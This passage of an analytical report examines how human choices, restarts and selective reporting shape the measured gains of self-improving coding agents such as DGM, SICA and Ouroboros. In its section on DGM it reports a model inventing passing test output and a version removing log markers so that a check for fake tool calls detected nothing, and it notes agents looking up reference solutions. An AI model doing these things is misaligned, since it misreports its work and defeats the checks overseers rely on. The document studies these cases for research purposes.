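Restarting makes the most difference when the first few changes shape the rest of the run. Robeyns and colleagues found that early changes had this effect in SICA, whose versions can read the code and results of all their predecessors. Early ideas often came back later as variations on the same theme. Poor first ideas, such as fixating on caching open files, often lowered the quality of later ones, and Robeyns and colleagues suggest that this could make results vary more from run to run. Failed changes stay in the archive and could in principle serve as warnings, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

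In the project's description, the developers list reducing the variance between runs as future work and attribute that variance to the influence of early features. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the description on its page *self_improving_coding_agent*.

A researcher could simply read the first few ideas, decide that they are poor and start again. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed. The chance of at least one success in four independent runs is

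1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

A team that runs the system four times and publishes the best run will have a success to report 76% of the time. If the paper doesn't mention the other three runs, readers will think the method is far more reliable than it is.

Restarting is also cheap if bad runs can be identified early. SICA's 15-iteration run cost about $7,000, so three iterations would cost roughly $1,400. At a 30% success rate, a team needs an average of 3.3 starts per success. If it can abandon the failures after three iterations, the total averages about $10,300, compared with $23,300 for finishing every run.

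Abandoning some starts is an acceptable way to use a system, and a program could apply the same rule without a person. The success rate and the cost should still include the abandoned starts. A person who chooses which starts to abandon also selects the ideas that the rest of the run will build on.

DGM should need fewer restarts than SICA. Its outer loop can begin a new lineage from the starting agent at any point, so a poor first idea doesn't have to affect everything that follows.

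### How many runs stand behind a result

Outsiders can judge the role of luck only if the makers repeat a run and report every result. DGM's three Polyglot runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores on 50 tasks are multiples of 2%, and the only three such scores that fit these figures are 38%, 42% and 42%. The run in the main results was therefore probably the worst of the three.

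Three runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. If results follow a normal distribution and three runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.2 to 14.5 points. Three good results in a row are also limited evidence of reliability, because a method that works only 37% of the time would produce them in one case out of 20.

DGM's better-known SWE-bench result appears to rest on one run. Zhang and colleagues give the time and cost of the "single run" presented in their results, and they checked DGM's stability only on Polyglot. They also did preliminary runs but don't report how many or how they ended. The gain is too large to be luck in testing, but it is unknown how often another run would do as well.

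Yin and colleagues ran six independent improvement cycles for each benchmark, with up to 30 iterations in each. They do not say in the main text whether the 64.2% on MGSM is an average or the result of the best cycle. Their margin of ±3.4 points comes from resampling the test questions and does not cover differences between cycles. If they reported the best cycle, failures would show in the score only if all six cycles failed. At a failure rate of 14%, that would happen less than once in 100,000 sets of six.

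SICA is the least documented of the three systems. Robeyns and colleagues report scores for one run on coding tasks and one on reasoning tasks, even though they warn that results vary between runs.

### Human changes to the tests

Robeyns and colleagues say that the agent created two of SICA's four coding benchmarks "through manual prompting", which presumably means that a person asked for them and the agent wrote the code. In the file-editing benchmark, the agent has to turn a file from a real project into its next saved version. In the other, it has to find where a project defines a given name.

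People decided what to test, though the agent may have written every line. File editing was the starting agent's obvious weakness, so a better editor would raise the score on both this benchmark and SWE-bench Verified. Both new benchmarks have scores for the starting agent, which suggests that they were ready before the run and count as starting conditions.

The benchmark for finding definitions was also faulty. Robeyns and colleagues blame its low scores, between 31% and 43% throughout the run, on poor data, such as names from external libraries that were not installed. If somebody had repaired the benchmark after the tenth iteration, later versions of the agent would have scored higher without being any better. A fair comparison would then have required retesting all the earlier versions.

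SICA's published file layout puts the benchmark definitions in the same folder as the agent's source code. The layout alone doesn't show whether the outer loop always used the original definitions or each version's own copy. An outsider would therefore need to check that no version had changed its own tests.

People can also change the scoring after a test is over. Razzhigaev and colleagues compared Ouroboros with OpenAI's Codex on SWE-bench Pro and found that both agents had looked up reference solutions online or in the projects' histories. They removed every task where either agent had done so. On the remaining 655 tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant. They write that the filter reverses the interpretation of the raw gap, so Ouroboros had presumably been ahead before the tasks were removed. The same rule applied to both agents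 and hurt the researchers' own system, so bias in their favor is unlikely.

### DGM's faked tool calls

The best-documented case of an agent defeating a human-written check comes from a side experiment with DGM. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes faked tool use when its input became very long. In one log, it wrote a command for running tests, followed by invented output in which all six tests passed. It then explained what each test had verified, although no test had run. Such fake logs become part of the agent's context, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, a company that took part in the project. The agent may later rely on them as proof that its code works.

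Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run of 150 iterations to fix the problem of fake tool use. They tested each version on three SWE-bench tasks and gave it up to two points per task, one for avoiding fake tool use and another for using tools in every call to the model. To detect fakes, the agent's program added markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call.

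The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents because they had found that agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. This suggests that they first tried the experiment with visible functions and then changed the setup. They do not report how many such trials they ran.

Version 114 got a perfect average of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to detect. Hiding the functions could not prevent this, because the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent and could be edited.

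In the published code, the change looks like ordinary tidying. It replaces the markers with a neater record of each tool call, and a comment describes this as using a structured format. It is hard to tell from the code whether the model was trying to defeat the check or broke it while reorganizing the log. The outer loop would have rewarded the edit either way.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to DGM's traceable record of every change. Zhang and colleagues classified version 114 as "objective hacking", which they liken to reward hacking. They presented version 96, which had scored 1.67, as a partial solution that did not cheat. Among other things, its lineage had begun removing fake tool calls from the model's text. Without that human judgment, the run would have ended with a useless fix that had a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues do not report in the paper whether anyone removed version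 114 from the archive or repeated the run with markers that the agents could not change.

Fake test logs are unlikely to have raised DGM's main SWE-bench scores in the same way. The benchmark runs its own tests after the agent has finished, so inventing a successful result would not raise the agent's score.

### Hope's visitors, reviewers and unprompted tasks

Human contact was an exception in the runs described so far, but Hope, the public instance of Ouroboros, has been in contact with people since it started in February 2026. By 6 August, about 3,600 people had reached it through web chat, voice calls, Telegram, Discord, Twitter/X, website comments and email.

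These visitors cannot change the code directly, because public messages cannot call the tools that save code changes, restart the program, run shell commands or edit Hope's description of its identity. Suggestions and complaints go into the same list as the faults Hope detects itself. Hope can also start work without a human prompt. A background loop opens maintenance and improvement tasks, and completing one improvement task can schedule the next.

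The program first runs fixed checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed edit. A panel of language models then judges the edit against a written "constitution", a set of principles that Hope cannot delete or replace. If too few models respond, the edit cannot get a clean pass. Afterwards, the program checks the fingerprint again and cancels the edit if it was altered during the review.

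The human owner controls how strictly self-edits are limited and reviewed. One setting can block self-editing, limit it to ordinary files, or also allow edits to protected files after review. Another setting adds a reviewer that looks at the whole codebase. Restoring an earlier approved version requires no new review. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

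They published these counters for the 161 days:

| Counter | Value |
|---|---|
| Public messages handled | 222,474 |
| Voice calls | 3,166 |
| Emails | 5,507 |
| Spending on models | $110,600 |
| Self-modification commits (saved changes to its own code) | 1,085 |
| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Reviewed attempts at a self-edit | 1,522 |
| Recent share of reviews that blocked the edit | 63.5% |
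| Types of recurring fault | 40 |
| Recurrences of those faults | 659 |

Hope did a lot of work on its own code, making almost seven commits a day. It made 94.2% of the commits, which leaves about 65 by someone else, whether the figure of 1,085 counts all commits or only Hope's. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not describe those 65, which could be trivial corrections or could include repairs that Hope needed to keep working.

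The review figures are also hard to reconcile. If all 1,085 commits came from the 1,522 reviewed attempts, reviewers blocked about 29% of attempts over the whole period. The recent blocking rate of 63.5% would mean that reviewers had become much stricter or the edits much worse. Alternatively, many commits may not have gone through the reviews counted here.

### Credit when human contact never stops

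Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two of Hope's repairs. The first, a guard against duplicate messages, began with reports from the public. Hope detected the second fault itself. Its in-depth reviews of its own code kept stopping because the review material had become too long for the model, though the error made the model appear unavailable. Hope replaced the program that assembled the material with one that estimates its size and prioritizes the files most connected to the rest of the code.

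The agent seems to deserve credit for both diagnoses and both repairs. People found the first fault, and finding it may have been the hardest part, since a program that sends a message twice may have no sign that anything is wrong. The second case is better evidence of independent work, though Hope's memory contains months of conversation with people, and it would be hard to prove that none of it helped.

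One way to measure the human contribution would be to run two copies of Hope from the same version and let only one talk to the public. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that they followed a single lineage without a comparison group. It would be simpler to count the commits that began with a message from a person. They should be able to do this, since they write that the system records the feedback or observation behind each change, but the published counters don't separate these commits from the rest.

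Nobody has published test scores for Hope's first and latest versions, so there is also no measured improvement to attribute to Hope or its visitors. The counters show how active Hope was. The benchmark results in the same paper, such as 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, come from frozen copies of Ouroboros on a separate lineage, with self-modification switched off.

### Manual fixes and the public repositories

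The public code of DGM and SICA might show manual repairs. A commit history lists saved changes in order, each with a date, an author's name and usually a short message. If the history covers every iteration, a reader can look for changes under a person's name and see exactly what they altered.

The repository that Zhang and colleagues published for DGM has only five commits, too few for a step-by-step history of 80 iterations, so finding no repair there would mean very little. They also link to a more useful folder, which holds the models' output from the experiments in the paper. A reader could use it to check whether each version's code matches what a model wrote. A change with no model output behind it would suggest that a person made it. The folder covers only those experiments, so it can't be used to count the preliminary runs.

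SICA's repository has even less history. Ecosyste.ms records one code upload and one event that made the project public. The repository is 713 kilobytes, far too small to hold full traces of a run that used about 250,000 tokens per problem. The program saves each version's code, test results and improvement logs locally, so Robeyns and colleagues probably had these records for their run.

Even a complete commit history would miss some human help. It would not record a restarted container or a deleted run, and anyone can change the author's name on a commit. Even a correct name may not show where the idea came from. For example, Hope's guard against duplicate messages would normally appear as the agent's own commit, and readers would not learn that people in a chat channel had found the fault unless the commit message mentioned it.

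## How much of the gain the human steps explain

Even a complete list of human steps would leave open how much each of them mattered. That is a question about a run that did not happen: how far would the score have risen if people had taken one step differently and everything else had stayed the same? If G is the gain in score, h the step that people took and h′ the alternative, then

effect of the step = G(h) − G(h′)

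How much of the gain a human step explains depends on the alternative it is compared with. The starting agent explains the whole gain if the alternative is no starting agent, because there would be no run. It might explain very little if the alternative is another simple agent with a slightly better editor. A claim such as "people contributed 40% of the gain" is therefore meaningful only with a stated alternative.

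Keeping everything else the same is also hard. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), comparing two improvers requires the same starting states, equal access to resources and the same evaluation. A reader can't tell from a stronger final agent alone which part of the process made it stronger.

### DGM with an unchanging modifier

The DGM paper includes one comparison that nearly meets these conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran the system again with the starting agent making every modification. The outer loop still kept an archive, drew parents from it and tested their offspring, so useful changes could accumulate. But even when a parent had a better editor, the starting agent rewrote that parent's code with its own crude one.

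| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best version when the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best version in the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Share of the full gain without improved editors | 19/30 = 63% | 14/24 = 58% |

The 63% of DGM's gain is the combined effect of everything the two runs had in common: the starting agent, the base model, the diagnosis prompt and the selection rules. Only some of that is human input, and language models proposed every change and wrote the code, so the figure does not divide the gain between people and the program.

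The remaining 37% of the gain also involved human input. The full run used the same prompt and rules, and its evolved agents might have gained nothing extra without them. The test isolates the value of letting improved versions do the editing.

The run with a fixed modifier shows that most of the gain on both benchmarks did not depend on improved agents doing the editing. Li and colleagues, who proposed the zero-to-one scheme, argue that this run should be competitive if the full result came only from a fixed modifier, and they conclude that it is not. That is a fair argument that a fixed modifier does not account for all of the gain.

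The 11-point gap on SWE-bench is also quite uncertain. A score of 39.0% corresponds to 78 of 200 tasks and to no whole number out of 60, so the best agent in that run must have taken the larger test. The 50.0% is probably 100 of the same 200 tasks. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.39 × 0.61/200) = 0.049

or 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points. If the 30-point total is exact, the unchanging modifier reached somewhere between 31% and 96% of the gain. The real error is probably smaller, because both agents faced the same tasks and presumably failed many of the same hard ones.

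On Polyglot, the gap is five tasks out of 50, or 10 points, with a standard error of 9.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The full system's three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, and using that figure instead of 38.0% lowers the share from 58% to 52%.

These errors reflect only chance variation in testing. The unchanging modifier, like the alternative selection rules, apparently had only one run on each benchmark. Another run might have started with better or worse ideas and produced a different result.

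The two SWE-bench runs also differed in cost, at about $22,000 for the full system and $10,000 for the unchanging modifier. This is partly because only 26 of the unchanging modifier's 80 versions (32.5%) could still edit code, compared with 41 versions in the full run. Testing 26 versions on 60 tasks costs about $9,100, and testing 41 costs about $14,400.

Better editing tools lead to fewer broken versions, so the larger number of candidates is partly an effect of self-modification. Still, the money spent on the full run would have paid for about 176 iterations with the unchanging modifier instead of 80. Zhang and colleagues found that this modifier's gains tapered off quickly, so the extra iterations might not have helped much, but at equal cost the gap would probably be somewhat smaller.

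### The same test in SelfSearch and Hyperagents

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a starting agent adapted from DGM's. Its agents see no benchmark tasks or scores during the run. Each reads records of earlier editing sessions, including failed tool calls, and then revises its own code. Two lineages run side by side for ten generations and share their records. Both final agents then attempt 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the table gives the average of the two.

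| | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full system | 76.2% | 86.7% |

With DeepSeek, the full system gained six tasks on average and the unchanging modifier gained two and a half, which is 42% of the full system's gain. With GPT, the full system gained one and a half tasks and the unchanging modifier lost half a task, so its share is −33%. A negative share can't be read as a division of credit, and it arises here because the total gain is so small. Yang and colleagues ran one search per setting and leave consistency across independent searches to further work.

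The two columns also differ in the goals people wrote for the agents. Yang and colleagues refined the wording in pilot searches, where they read the agents' edits but did not test the agents on benchmarks. In the GPT prompt, the goal is an agent that is better at improving agents. The DeepSeek prompt adds the goal of better task-solving and includes design guidance, such as checking that the model can call a new tool correctly. DeepSeek gained more, but no run swapped the prompts, so it is unclear whether the wording contributed.

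*Hyperagents* compares a frozen meta agent with the full system, using five runs per setting. In the robot task, the median score with the frozen meta agent rose from 0.060 to 0.213, which is 49% of the full system's gain from 0.060 to 0.372. In paper review, the frozen meta agent achieved none of the gain because its median run never got past the format error.

A human rule may have contributed to that zero. Zhang and colleagues had each run work on both tasks at once, and an agent that failed the first small test on either task got no full test on either. An agent that had fixed its paper-review answers but wrote a broken reward function for the robot task would have scored poorly on both. The full system ran under the same rule, but the rule may have hurt the weaker modifier more.

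Across these six comparisons, the share of the gain that the human steps explain ranges from below zero to 63%. It seems to depend a good deal on how well the first modifier could already do the kind of editing the tasks required, so the share in one system is weak evidence about the share in another.

### Why the shares need not add up

Suppose that a run with plain instructions and an unchanging modifier gains nothing. Better instructions alone add 5 points, self-modification alone adds 10, and the two together add 30. The credit for each then depends on which one is counted first:

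| Order of counting | Credit to instructions | Credit to self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions first | 5 | 25 |
| Self-modification first | 20 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 12.5 | 17.5 |

Removing one component at a time from the complete system would show losses of 20 and 25 points, which add up to 45 even though the total gain is 30. Adding one at a time to the bare system would show gains of 5 and 10, which fall 15 points short of the total. Both sets of measurements would be correct. They differ because 15 of the 30 points appear only when both components are present, and no experiment can determine which component those points belong to.

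Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It splits the 15 shared points equally, so the credits add up to 30. The equal split is a convention, and someone who thinks the instructions only allowed self-modification to reach its potential might reasonably prefer a different split.

Published results show the same pattern. In DGM's SWE-bench runs, removing self-modification lowered the score by 11 points and removing the archive lowered it by 27. Together these losses come to 38 points, more than the full gain of 30. The DGM paper (Zhang et al.) reports no run with both removed. If such a run had gained nothing, averaging over the two orders in which the components could be added would give self-modification 7 points and the archive 23. People wrote the archive's rules, but they shouldn't be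 credited with all 23 points, because the archive is useful only if the agents produce something worth keeping.

In SelfSearch with DeepSeek, freezing the modifier and withholding the records each lowered the score by 2.9 points. Together these losses come to 5.8 points, more than the entire gain of 5.0. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent trains a model's weights. Its harness raised the score by 11.61 points, and replacing three of the harness's procedures one at a time lowered the score by 7.12, 5.06 and 9.22 points, or 21.40 in total. People had designed these procedures, so the experiment comes close to measuring human steps directly. All three evidently mattered, but dividing each loss by the gain and adding the shares would attribute 184% of the gain to people.

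The effects of components can also overlap, so their separate gains add up to more than their joint gain. In *Hyperagents*, for example, the transferred meta and task agents had gains of 0.620 and 0.100 alone, but 0.630 together.

### Simple search with the same human set-up

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) removed most of the search machinery from systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that solve a fixed problem, and left the human set-up in place.

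Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple methods. Random sampling sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, picks a few at random from those that ran, and adds them to the prompt for the next batch. Neither method favors better programs as starting points for new ones. They mainly compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI with tens of adjustable settings. For machine learning competitions, they used AIDE, the agent from which Weco derived its starting agent AIDE₀.

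| Tasks and budget | Compared with | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimization problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so a count of six out of nine does not prove that sequential sampling is better. But ShinkaEvolve did not win clearly, as it should have if its elaborate search procedure were the main source of its results.

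Human knowledge in the prompt seems to have made more difference. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt contains expert hints, including the best known result, the likely mix of circle sizes and a suitable software package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs with these hints and in one of three with a minimal prompt. This is suggestive at best, since four successes in six runs would split this way one time in five even if the prompt made no difference.

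The same hints made the simple methods worse. Random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's author had seen ShinkaEvolve's mistakes and written the hints to prevent them. Someone seems to have done much the same with tool definitions in DGM's Polyglot prompt. Such advice helps only a system that makes those mistakes, so the value of a human instruction measured on one system can't be assumed for another.

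In the clearest case, people's changes to how a problem was set up improved the result more than the automated search had. The task was to find a function that gives as low a bound as possible for a mathematical inequality. The best bound had been 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, lowered it to 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods, all searching among sums of four terms from a certain family of functions. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to make the calculation more stable, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482.

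The new set-up lowered the bound by 0.0039, while searching within the old one had lowered it by 0.0002. None of the systems could have made this change, because it was in the fixed code that defines and scores a solution. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that further progress depends more on such human choices than on the search procedure.

This conclusion applies only partly to DGM. In code evolution, the program being improved never becomes the one doing the rewriting, so the simple methods can't show whether a better agent makes better edits, which is the question DGM's 11-point gap concerns. A mathematical bound is also easy to check and gives the same result each time, whereas SWE-bench scores are noisy and expensive to obtain.

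Another of their experiments is closer to DGM. It compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling as ways to design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, with up to ten model calls per question. Zhang and colleagues copied ADAS's unchanging modifier for their DGM test. Each method's best scaffold was chosen on the 2024 questions and then tested on the 2025 questions.

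Accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three automatic methods, but by only about 5% for a hand-made scaffold that queries the model several times and takes the most common answer. The hand-made scaffold also did better on the 2025 questions than any of the three. The automatic methods had largely picked scaffolds that scored well by chance. After ten repeats of the test, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was effectively tied with the one from random sampling, with a 49% chance of beating it.

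Nobody has published an equivalent baseline for DGM, in which the starting agent would make 80 separate edits to itself, none building on another, and keep the best result. It might do quite well, since most of the separate edits in ELITE's first successful round made large gains on their own. If it reached 39%, the unchanging modifier's whole gain could have come from one good edit, and building up changes over many iterations would have helped only when improved agents did the editing.

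### Tracing code down a lineage

Experiments like these are expensive, but the archive of a finished run already contains the code of every version. A reader could compare the versions along a lineage, mark each line as written by a person or an agent, and count how many human-written lines remain in the final agent.

Such a count would miss a lot of human input. The change that added line-by-line viewing to DGM's editor also deleted the human-written warning that the tool could not do this. The warning may well have prompted the improvement, but the count would leave it out because it was deleted. The count would also leave out the diagnosis prompt, which was never part of the agent's code.

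Scores in the archive don't show which change caused a gain. *MetaShare* (2026) points out that systems like DGM credit a whole agent rather than the mechanism that helped it. *MetaShare* instead stores a short description of each attempted mechanism and whether it worked. This makes the record more useful to later agents, but a change can still look good because of something else in the same version.

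Recent work on copied software shows that survival and usefulness are only loosely connected. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the zero-to-one scheme, studies what happens when someone takes a leaked scaffold, has an automatic system rewrite it, and passes the result off as original work. Its aim is to let the owner recognize the copy from its behavior.

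Li and colleagues' test scaffold plays ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. It includes a table of where each kind of object usually turns up. Some places are almost equally likely (an apple may be on a side table, in the fridge or on a dining table), so the owner can use a secret key to set their order without affecting play. The owner then watches where the agent looks first and compares its searches with the key. Li and colleagues detected the key in 62 of 76 copies whose table file had gone through at least one accepted rewrite.

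The key survived in the table but had no measurable benefit. In 1,000 games, keyed tables changed the success rate by −0.4 percentage points (interval −1.5 to 0.7) compared with tables in plain order of frequency. The table as a whole raised the success rate by 4.6 points.

Files could also keep the old content and lose its benefit. When Li and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.6 to make the file look like a different program with the same behavior, the new files did worse than the originals. The success rate fell by 6.7 points with files that kept at least half of the key and by 6.2 points with those that did not.

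Survival depended mostly on which model did the rewriting. Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% of the key's order per rewrite. gpt-oss-120b kept only 0.2%, because it tended to replace most of the table with a remark such as "same as original", and the system saved the shortened file. For one version of the table, a comment with an instruction to keep it reduced Qwen3.6's losses from 52.5% of rewrites to 11.4%. A high count of surviving human lines may therefore only reflect careful copying by the model or a comment with an instruction to keep them.

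Li and colleagues did not test coding agents like DGM, which edit files with tools instead of rewriting them in full. But they cite work by Roesner and Kohno in which a poisoned component persisted for 8 to 21 generations in DGM and SICA, so persistence alone does not show that a component contributed to the gain.

A lineage is more useful for choosing which experiments to run. Researchers can remove one inherited feature from the final agent and retest the agent. At DGM's prices, a test on 200 SWE-bench tasks costs about $1,170, far less than a new run. The test shows how much the finished agent relies on the feature, but not how the run would have gone without it, because later versions might have found a substitute.

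### The comparisons still missing

No published experiment on DGM varies one human step, keeps the rest fixed and repeats each setting. The table lists possible experiments of this kind on SWE-bench, assuming five runs per setting and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $22,000 per run.

| Human step | New runs | Closest existing evidence | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | Begin with an editor that can already show selected lines and replace a string | ELITE's run from mini-swe-agent, which also changed the model | $110,000 |
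| Change instruction | Keep the format but remove the design advice and examples | Adapted prompt in *Hyperagents*; teams with and without directions | $110,000 |
| Survival rules | Change the 40% threshold or the formula for choosing parents | DGM's archive tests, apparently one run each | $110,000 |
| Interventions | Rerun the original set-up with nobody touching it | None | $110,000 |

The untouched reruns would also serve as the control group for the other three rows, so the whole program would cost about $440,000. A setting that produces many broken versions would cost less, as the one with the unchanging modifier did. Each run takes about two weeks, but all 20 could run at the same time.

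A neutral instruction must keep the answer format, or the comparison will measure the effect of unreadable answers instead of the effect of the advice.

When runs begin with different starting agents, the one with the larger gain can have the lower final score. In mathematics grading, DGM-H rose from 0.0 to a median of 0.610 with the crude starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also began a run with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that other researchers had built by hand, and a meta agent from an earlier run. That run rose from 0.670 to 0.700, so it ended with the better agent even though the gain from the crude start was about twenty times as large. A report on such an experiment should therefore give both the gain and the final score, as with the human-tuned agent that Weco used as a reference for AIDE².

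For repairs, a cheaper method is to copy the run when somebody wants to step in. One copy continues with the repair and the other without it. If a DGM run is copied halfway through, running the second copy to the end adds about $11,000. A few continuations of each kind would be better, since a single pair could differ by chance.

Testing the steps one at a time would not show how to divide credit for gains that depend on several steps together. Averaging each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added would divide it, but requires testing every combination of settings. With two options each for the starting agent, the instruction and the survival rules, there are eight combinations. Repeating each five times would take 40 runs and cost $880,000. Adding self-modification as a fourth component would double the number of combinations to 16.

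These prices are from 2025, and similar experiments have since become much cheaper. For comparison with SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues ran a small archive-based search with DeepSeek models, using ten test tasks to guide ten revisions. The search cost $7.90 and raised the score on 110 other SWE-bench Verified tasks from 81.8% to 86.4%, a gain of five tasks. Testing the final agent adds about two dollars. Five runs per setting are too few to study such a small gain, but a hundred runs would cost about $1,000, less than a twentieth of the price of DGM's single run on SWE-bench.

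## What reports disclose and what an auditable run would record

Researchers can vary a human step in an experiment only if they know it happened. Outsiders have to rely on what a system's developers publish, and some teams publish far more than others.

### Disclosure in five systems

In the table below, "reported as none" means the makers state that there was none. "Not reported" means they don't address the question, so the number could be zero or twenty. For SICA and ELITE, the entries cover the main text of the paper and any public code.

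| | DGM | SICA | AIDE² | ELITE | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | Public | Public | Described, no link to code | Described; its second starting agent, mini-swe-agent, is public | Public |
| Change instructions | Printed in full | Agents' prompts printed | Not printed | In an appendix | Prompts are in the public code |
| Full archive | Promised; folder of model output linked | Scores of all versions, but not their code | Plot of all grades, with examples of rejected proposals | Scores along one run | Traces for frozen versions, counters for Hope |
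| Number of runs | One on SWE-bench, three on Polyglot | One on coding, one on reasoning | Three complete, six shorter | Three with each of two models, one from mini-swe-agent | One live agent, Hope; others exist |
| Discarded runs | Preliminary runs mentioned, not counted | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Failed benchmark attempts kept; nothing on other live agents |
| Interventions | Reported as none | Not reported | Run called autonomous, no details | Not reported | Some reported, no full list |

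When a report doesn't mention human repairs, readers easily assume there were none. A team that reports two small repairs can then look less successful than a team that made ten and reported none. If every team had to answer the same questions, disclosing repairs would be less of a disadvantage.

Robeyns and colleagues write in the SICA paper that sub-agents help the benchmark tasks run "entirely autonomously, without human direction and guidance". This describes an agent working on a test problem, and leaves open whether anyone stepped in between the run's 15 iterations. They also describe the starting agent in two conflicting ways, which shows why the code itself has to be public.

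AIDE² documents its runs better than the other reports do, but its code worse. Besides the three complete runs, Srikanth and colleagues report six runs of 50 steps each, which they call an ignition test. All six began by improving AIDE₄₇, an agent from the middle of the main run. AIDE₄₇ also wrote the edits in three runs, and the human-tuned production agent wrote them in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ writing the edits and 0.782 with the production agent. The runs with AIDE₄₇ got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs differed so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They plot every run, so readers can see the spread. If they had shown only the best run with AIDE₄₇, readers could have mistaken it for evidence that self-improvement speeds itself up.

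They also report that about a quarter of the graded rewrites the outer loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores visible to the agents, and failed only on the hidden data. This shows how often a rule that used only the visible scores would have accepted a change that didn't hold up.

The ELITE paper, by Ren and colleagues, reports the outcome of each of the ten generations in one run. Five produced an accepted update, three failed while the system was compiling its list of ideas, and automatic checks rejected the results of the other two. The main text does not mention whether anyone intervened in the run after a failure.

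Ouroboros has the most careful procedure, but Razzhigaev and colleagues describe it only for benchmark tests. Their software writes a manifest before each test and keeps every requested task in an append-only ledger, including skipped tasks, timeouts and infrastructure failures. The published record for Hope, the agent that rewrites itself, contains counters instead. The public can therefore check a frozen agent's failures task by task, but there is no comparable public list of what people did to Hope.

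### DGM's phrase "without human intervention"

Of the five, only DGM's makers come close to reporting no interventions at all. In an appendix on costs, Zhang and colleagues contrast DGM's "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention" with companies' practice of paying expert engineers to build leading coding agents. Their point is that DGM spends money on model calls where a company would spend it on salaries.

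The same paper discloses many human decisions. The researchers wrote the starting agent, the diagnosis prompt and the formula for choosing parents. They chose o1 for the diagnosis because they thought it reasoned better than other models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) for SWE-bench after preliminary tests. They also set how many parents the outer loop draws at once (two on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot) and how random the models' answers are.

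Both statements are true if "intervention" means an act during the run. The researchers made these decisions before launching the program, which then chose parents, edited code and tested the results for two weeks. Zhang and colleagues don't define the phrase, and a reader who sees only the sentence containing it could easily conclude that people contributed nothing to the gain, which is false.

Even read narrowly, a claim of no human intervention depends on where the run begins. Zhang and colleagues set the 40% threshold for the larger test after looking at noise in preliminary runs. Suppose a team runs its system for ten iterations, dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and starts again, and does this five times. The team can truthfully report that the sixth run had no human intervention, even though people intervened five times in the project that produced it. There is no sign that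 DGM's preliminary runs were like this, but without their number and what changed between them, the claim covers only the last part of the work.

The paper's ethics statement adds that the archive of changes makes rollback possible. A rollback would be an intervention, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any, and the cost appendix suggests there were none.

Zhang and colleagues also promised in their reproducibility statement to release all code, full agent logs, the test programs and the complete archive, including every code change, prompt and configuration. They seem to have kept most of this promise. The public repository has the starting agent, the prompts, the outer loop and both test programs. As of August 2026, its README links to a Google Drive folder that they say holds all the model output from the paper's experiments.

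The README doesn't mention the archive, the code changes or the configurations by name. An outsider could probably rebuild many of the changes from the output, since the models wrote them. The folder is also a weak record, because its owner can replace or delete a file and visitors may have no way to tell.

### Practices from mathematics, a conference and driverless cars

Other fields have had to report how much people helped a machine, and their solutions fail in instructive ways.

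Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a human-AI interaction card in a February 2026 paper on Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research. The card lists the main exchanges between people and the AI behind a result. It accompanies an autonomy rating with three levels, for mainly human work, collaboration and essentially autonomous work. A separate scale rates the importance of the mathematics, so that an easy result doesn't look important just because a machine found it alone.

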